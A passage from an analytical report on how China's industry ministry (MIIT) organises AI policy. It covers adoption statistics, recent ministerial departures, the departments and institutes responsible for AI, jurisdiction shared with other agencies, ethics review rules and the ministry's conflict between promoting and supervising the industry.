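Both officials also said that more than 30% of larger companies use AI. Ke was referring to industrial companies, including mines and utilities, while Wei was referring only to manufacturers. "Larger" is a statistical term for companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so it includes many fairly small factories. China has about half a million such industrial companies, so roughly 150,000 would be using AI.

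That would be very broad adoption, but the figure doesn't measure how much each company uses AI. A factory with one AI camera for checking defects may count the same as one that uses AI for scheduling, maintenance and quality control. Neither official said what counted as use or cited an outside survey. CCID described mostly small pilots at the end of 2023, and the 30% figure could be accurate even if many companies were still at that stage.

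Wei's other figures allow a rough comparison with the ministry's targets.

| Measure | Target | Reported in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial datasets | 100 by 2027 | Over 500 |
| Industrial agents | 1,000 by 2027 | Over 100 promoted |
| Applications | 500 in wide use by 2027 | Over 1,000 identified; 285 typical cases published |
| National and industry standards | Over 50 new ones by 2026 | 100 or more |
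| International standards | Part in at least 20 by 2026 | Leading work on over 70 |

The ministry reached five times its dataset target in less than a year, which suggests that the target was too low or that the standard for a "high-quality" dataset is not very high. The number of agents had reached only about a tenth of its target. Agents are harder to produce because they have to work with a factory's machines and software.

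The ministry's spending and promotion have also grown. The business news site 财经网 (2026) reported 18 AI pilot zones in October, up from eleven in the 2023 task round, and a national AI industry investment fund with a total size of 60 billion yuan. MIIT had also held nearly 30 events to match AI suppliers with manufacturers. More than 5,000 companies attended, a number equal to only about 1% of the country's larger industrial companies.

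### Two departures and a vacancy

On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed an earlier Politburo decision to expel Jin from the Party for serious violations of discipline and law, as C114通信网 reported. He was the second MIIT minister in a row to lose his Party membership, after Xiao. The next day, the ministry's Party leadership group declared support for the decision.

Li, by contrast, left to become Party secretary of Anhui province. Xinhua announced the appointment on 23 September, a few days after he had led meetings at the ministry on advanced manufacturing. He formally remained minister until 6 November. The presidential order removing him named no successor, and none had been appointed by early December.

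Ke Jixin has since been the ministry's most visible leader. On 30 October he presented the Central Committee's decisions to the ministry's Party leadership group and senior staff, according to the ministry. He also chaired a ministry-wide anti-corruption meeting on 27 November. The ministry still calls him a vice minister and member of the Party leadership group, not acting minister or secretary. C114通信网 had listed three other officials ahead of him in September, so his place on that list alone does not explain his prominence. He appears to be running much of the ministry's daily business, but the Party has not announced that he is in charge.

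### Whether the ministers changed AI policy

After Jin replaced Xiao, the ministry gave more attention to general AI and humanoid robots, and in 2023 it took over functions from MOST. Any minister would probably have moved in this direction, since ChatGPT appeared in the same period and the ministry had already set a task for large models in 2021, before Jin arrived.

Under Li the emphasis shifted again, from future industries to AI in ordinary factories. The State Council's "AI+" policy explains this better than Li's preferences do, because MIIT and seven other agencies wrote the manufacturing policy to carry out "AI+". Much of Jin's programme continued. The 2025 tasks included humanoid robots, and the 2026 policy calls for places to test and train them. Li may have influenced the pace or the choice of projects, but the published documents do not show it.

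Li's departure has brought no visible change so far. Three days before his move was announced, Vice Minister Xin Guobin promised to develop open-source models and extend AI in manufacturing, according to IT之家's *工信部副部长辛国斌：大力发展开源基座模型和垂类模型，深入推进 AI+ 制造* (2026). Wei described much the same programme in October. In early December Ke attended a conference in Jinan where organisers launched a national campaign to bring AI to small companies, according to the ministry's report on the visit. Ten weeks is a short time to judge by, though, and officials had probably planned the campaign before Li left.

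## Which departments handle AI, and where the ministry's authority stops

MIIT does not appear to have a department for AI alone, as none of its known departments has artificial intelligence in its name. Several departments write AI policy for the industries they oversee. The Science and Technology Department does the most AI work and seems to coordinate the others.

This department wrote the draft AI standards guide that MIIT opened for two weeks of public comment in January 2024. Its head, Wei Wei, presented the ministry's AI programme at a government press conference in October 2026, covering factories, consumer devices, standards and ethics, according to the Beijing News. Earlier, during the pandemic in 2020, it had companies and the AI pilot zones hurry to develop robots, automatic temperature checks and software for reading CT scans, by its own account in 中国电子报 (2021). The coordinating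 role fits its ordinary duties, since it handles standards and technology for all of the ministry's industries, while many other departments look after one sector.

### What a document number shows

Chinese ministries number their documents, and the number includes an abbreviation for the department in charge. This is useful because MIIT often publishes a policy without naming the department behind it. The MIIT notice for the 2025 open task competition is *gongxin ting ke han*, number 427 of 2025:

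- *gongxin* stands for the ministry
- *ting* is its General Office, which issued the notice
- *ke* is the Science and Technology Department
- *han* means "letter", one of the standard types of official document.

The three-year AI action plan of 2017 also has the code *ke*, so the same department was in charge of the ministry's main AI programmes both times. The plan to combine AI with the industrial internet has a different code, *xinguan*, for the Information and Communications Administration. That bureau also signed the official explanation of the plan in 中国电子报 in January 2026, which confirms this reading of the code.

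The code identifies the department in charge, but other departments may have written parts of the text. When MIIT issues a document with other agencies, it adds *lian*, meaning "joint", before the department's code.

### What the other departments do

Six other parts of the ministry have a clear share of AI work:

- The High-Tech Department handles national research programmes. Its code, *gaoxin*, is on the call for applications for 2024, *关于发布国家重点研发计划“高性能制造技术与重大装备”等16个重点专项2024年度项目申报指南的通知* (2024). The 16 programmes include intelligent robots, industrial software and advanced computing.
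- The Information Technology Development Department covers software and the digital upgrading of factories. Its tasks for 2022, which it described in 中国电子报, included promoting industrial internet platforms and writing standards for combining digital technology with manufacturing.
- The Electronic Information Department covers chips, servers, computers and phones. The growth plan for electronics manufacturing in 2025 and 2026, which MIIT issued with the market regulator, aims for a server industry worth more than 400 billion yuan.
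- The equipment industry departments, of which there are two, cover machinery, robots and vehicles. A notice of November 2023 from MIIT and three other ministries started a pilot for admitting automated cars to the market and the roads. Its code, *tongzhuang*, is that of the first equipment department.
- The telecoms development department plans networks and has a large part in computing power. Its head, Xie Cun, took part in a briefing in April 2026 at which Vice Minister Zhang Yunming described the ministry's plan to give small companies cheaper computing, as 中国电子报 reported.
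- The Cybersecurity Administration protects telecoms and internet networks, and is the likeliest home for the ministry's work on AI security. Vice Minister Xin Guobin said in August 2026 that MIIT would monitor AI risks, share information about them and maintain a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to 千龙网. Xin did not name a department, but under rules from 2021 makers of network products already report vulnerabilities to an MIIT platform.

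Computing power is the easiest of these fields to measure. Zhang put China's AI computing capacity at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, here at 16-bit precision. In July, according to 钛媒体, Vice Minister Ke Jixin put it at 2,185 EFLOPS, about 16% more. These totals measure installed capacity, not how much of it companies use.

The departments' work overlaps. Both the Information and Communications Administration and the Information Technology Development Department promote industrial internet platforms. The Administration wants to turn the platforms into "model pools" where factories can choose AI models, and to set up a national catalogue of industrial data. Wei also presented results in consumer electronics, including standards that grade the AI in seven types of product, such as phones, televisions and glasses.

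Outsiders can easily confuse the departments, too. In August, Beijing Daily identified Liu Yulin as head of telecoms development, the post Xie had held in April. But Liu was answering questions about software, which the information technology development department handles. Liu may have succeeded Xie, or the newspaper may have confused the departments' very similar names. Liu said a national open-source AI community had more than 11 million users and hosted over 70,000 models.

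### The 2023 transfer from the science ministry

The High-Tech Department came out of the government reorganisation of March 2023. The reform plan was meant to concentrate MOST on strategy, coordination and oversight of the whole research system. MOST handed its more practical duties to other ministries, and MIIT received three groups of them:

- plans and policies for developing high technology and turning it into industry
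- guidance of science parks, including the national high-tech zones
- guidance of science and technology services, technology markets and the intermediaries that connect researchers with companies.

The Party and the State Council did not publish the details of MIIT's own restructuring until 13 October, seven months later. Trivium China's *MoSTly done* (2023) attributes the delay to bargaining inside the government.

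MIIT split the new work between three departments, according to China Policy. The Planning Department took the science parks, and the Science and Technology Department took the services, markets and intermediaries. The High-Tech Department moved over from MOST with a new internal structure. Its five old technical divisions dealt with energy and transport, information technology, advanced manufacturing, materials, and modern services and aerospace. It now has six divisions:

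1. general work
2. major project coordination
3. industrial innovation capability
4. future industries
5. critical technologies I
6. critical technologies II

No division is dedicated to AI, and "critical technologies" could cover almost anything. AI projects probably go to whichever division handles the product they are part of, such as robots. Dropping the old information technology division also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who in the department is responsible for AI.

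The transfer gave MIIT real influence over research. Its management rules for the national programmes make the ministry responsible for their overall results, while specialised institutions manage the individual projects. In December 2025 MIIT (2025) invited applications for seven programmes, down from 16 the year before, again including intelligent robots and advanced computing. The programmes belong to the five-year plan that was then ending, so the drop does not prove that the ministry lost interest or money. Applicants still submit their projects through a national system on MOST's website.

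### CAICT and the other institutes

MIIT leaves much of its technical work to research institutes. The most important for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which drafts policy and standards and tests products. It also runs the online system that companies use to enter the open task competition.

CAICT's system only collects the applications, and the ministry chooses the participants. In 2025 most provinces could recommend up to 50 projects. Beijing, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan could each recommend another 20 because they offered their own support measures.

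CAICT also hosts and funds the secretariat of MIIT's AI standards committee. Under the ministry's proposal, the committee's standards cover five areas: common terms and tests, data and hardware, models, the running of AI systems, and safety and ethics. Its members come from AI companies, universities, research institutes, associations and other outside bodies. The committee was to start with the standards industry needed most urgently, especially those for large models.

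A secretariat usually organises the drafting and the meetings, so CAICT has considerable influence even though the members decide. Company engineers know which requirements are practical, but they have an interest in standards that their own products already meet. The committee does not control all Chinese AI standards. National standards go through other committees, and the main one for cybersecurity works under the CAC's guidance.

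Other institutes have narrower roles. The China Electronics Standardization Institute works on national standards, and a centre for industrial information security researches how to protect factory systems. CCID studies industrial policy and helps explain it to companies. Its president, Zhang Li, supported the "AI + manufacturing" opinions in a January 2026 commentary but acknowledged that China still had weaknesses in AI chips, basic software and core algorithms.

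On 20 September 2026 the State Council appointed Yu Xiaohui a vice minister of MIIT, Xinhua reported. Yu had been president and deputy Party secretary of CAICT, according to the state radio site 央广网. The announcement did not say which departments Yu would oversee. CAICT is behind much of the ministry's AI work, and Yu's appointment should make it easier for the institute's technical advice to reach the ministry's leaders.

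### Where other agencies take over

The CAC leads the regulation of AI services for the public and the content they may produce. In July 2023 it issued China's interim rules on generative AI together with six other bodies, including MIIT. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The CAC also led work on the 2025 rules for labelling AI-generated content, which MIIT co-signed with the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

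MIIT's signature matters because it licenses telecoms and internet services and can act against companies that break its own rules. But the State Council made the CAC responsible for internet content nationwide in August 2014, and MIIT cannot set rules for chatbot content alone.

The generative AI rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. They don't cover a steel company that uses a model to adjust a furnace in its own plant, though data and cybersecurity laws still apply. MIIT therefore handles most of the policy for AI in factories, mainly through standards, advice and support, but it shares the rule-making with other departments, as it did with the "AI + manufacturing" opinions.

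MIIT does not appear to be in charge of the AI law, the most important piece of AI legislation now planned. At briefings in summer 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up work on the law, while MIIT talked about computing power, according to CCTV News. MIIT's plans included clusters of AI chips, coordination with electricity supply, and standards for pricing computing services. The NDRC may not be the law's only drafter, however, and the national legislature has to pass it.

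Risk monitoring is less clearly divided. The NDRC also promised systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and less than a month later Xin promised that MIIT would monitor AI security risks. The NDRC could set up the national system while MIIT covers its own industries, but neither agency explained how their work would fit together.

MOST keeps responsibility for basic and applied basic research, the national laboratories, and the national major science and technology projects. Roughly, MOST oversees research into how something works, while MIIT oversees turning it into a product. This division is difficult to apply to AI because the same company often does both within months, and MIIT's own research programmes allow projects that start with basic research.

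### The ethics review rules

MIIT has a larger role in AI ethics review than in content regulation. Wei listed the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services among the policies the ministry is carrying out. The Measures build on general research ethics rules that MOST and nine other bodies issued in 2023.

The general rules apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee reviews a project before it starts and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Three kinds of AI work also need a second review by outside experts, whom the local government or the responsible ministry organises:

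- systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk.

An organisation that skips the review or provides false information can face penalties under existing laws and regulations. MIIT's draft of the AI rules, published in August 2025, took a similar approach and added local service centres that could carry out reviews for other organisations, which would help small companies that cannot staff their own committee.

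The weak point is that the first reviewer usually works for the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. Outside experts check only the most sensitive projects, and somebody has to identify those first. The system is also new. In July 2026 Ke promised a pilot programme for ethics review, and in August Xin reported that MIIT was organising reviews and services in several cities. Neither said how many projects had been reviewed or rejected, so the effect on companies is not yet measurable.

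### Promoting and supervising the same industry

These arrangements give MIIT a conflict of interest. Its officials cite the numbers of companies, sales and factories using AI as evidence of success, and strict supervision could reduce all three, at least in the short term. The conflict also exists within single departments. The Information and Communications Administration supervises internet companies while promoting AI on the industrial internet. CAICT helps write standards and tests products, so it has an interest in more standards and more testing.

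The ministry has previously overseen an industry while also working to limit its harms. It supervised the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration while leading China's work under the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, until the government moved the treaty work to the National Health Commission in 2018. AI differs from tobacco in that most of its uses are beneficial, but giving one ministry both roles creates a similar problem.

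The main argument for having MIIT supervise AI, rather than a new regulator, is that the work needs technical knowledge. To judge whether an AI system in a chemical plant is safe, officials have to understand both the software and the plant, and MIIT has departments and institutes for each. A new regulator would have to hire many of the same people. MIIT also has to agree joint policies with agencies that have different priorities, which is another safeguard.

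This reply is fairly convincing for public chatbots, where the CAC leads and does not depend on MIIT's growth targets. It is less convincing for factories, because several of the agencies that joined the "AI + manufacturing" opinions also want faster adoption, and most of the AI safety measures in the opinions are voluntary. Technical knowledge helps the ministry find problems, but does not give it a reason to slow an industry it is trying to expand.

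MIIT has binding power over carmakers because they need its approval to sell a model. In August 2026 Xin criticised "radical" designs that companies had put into cars without full testing, and mentioned safety incidents involving automated driving. The ministry was willing to criticise an industry it promotes, but the cars had already reached the market under its approval system.
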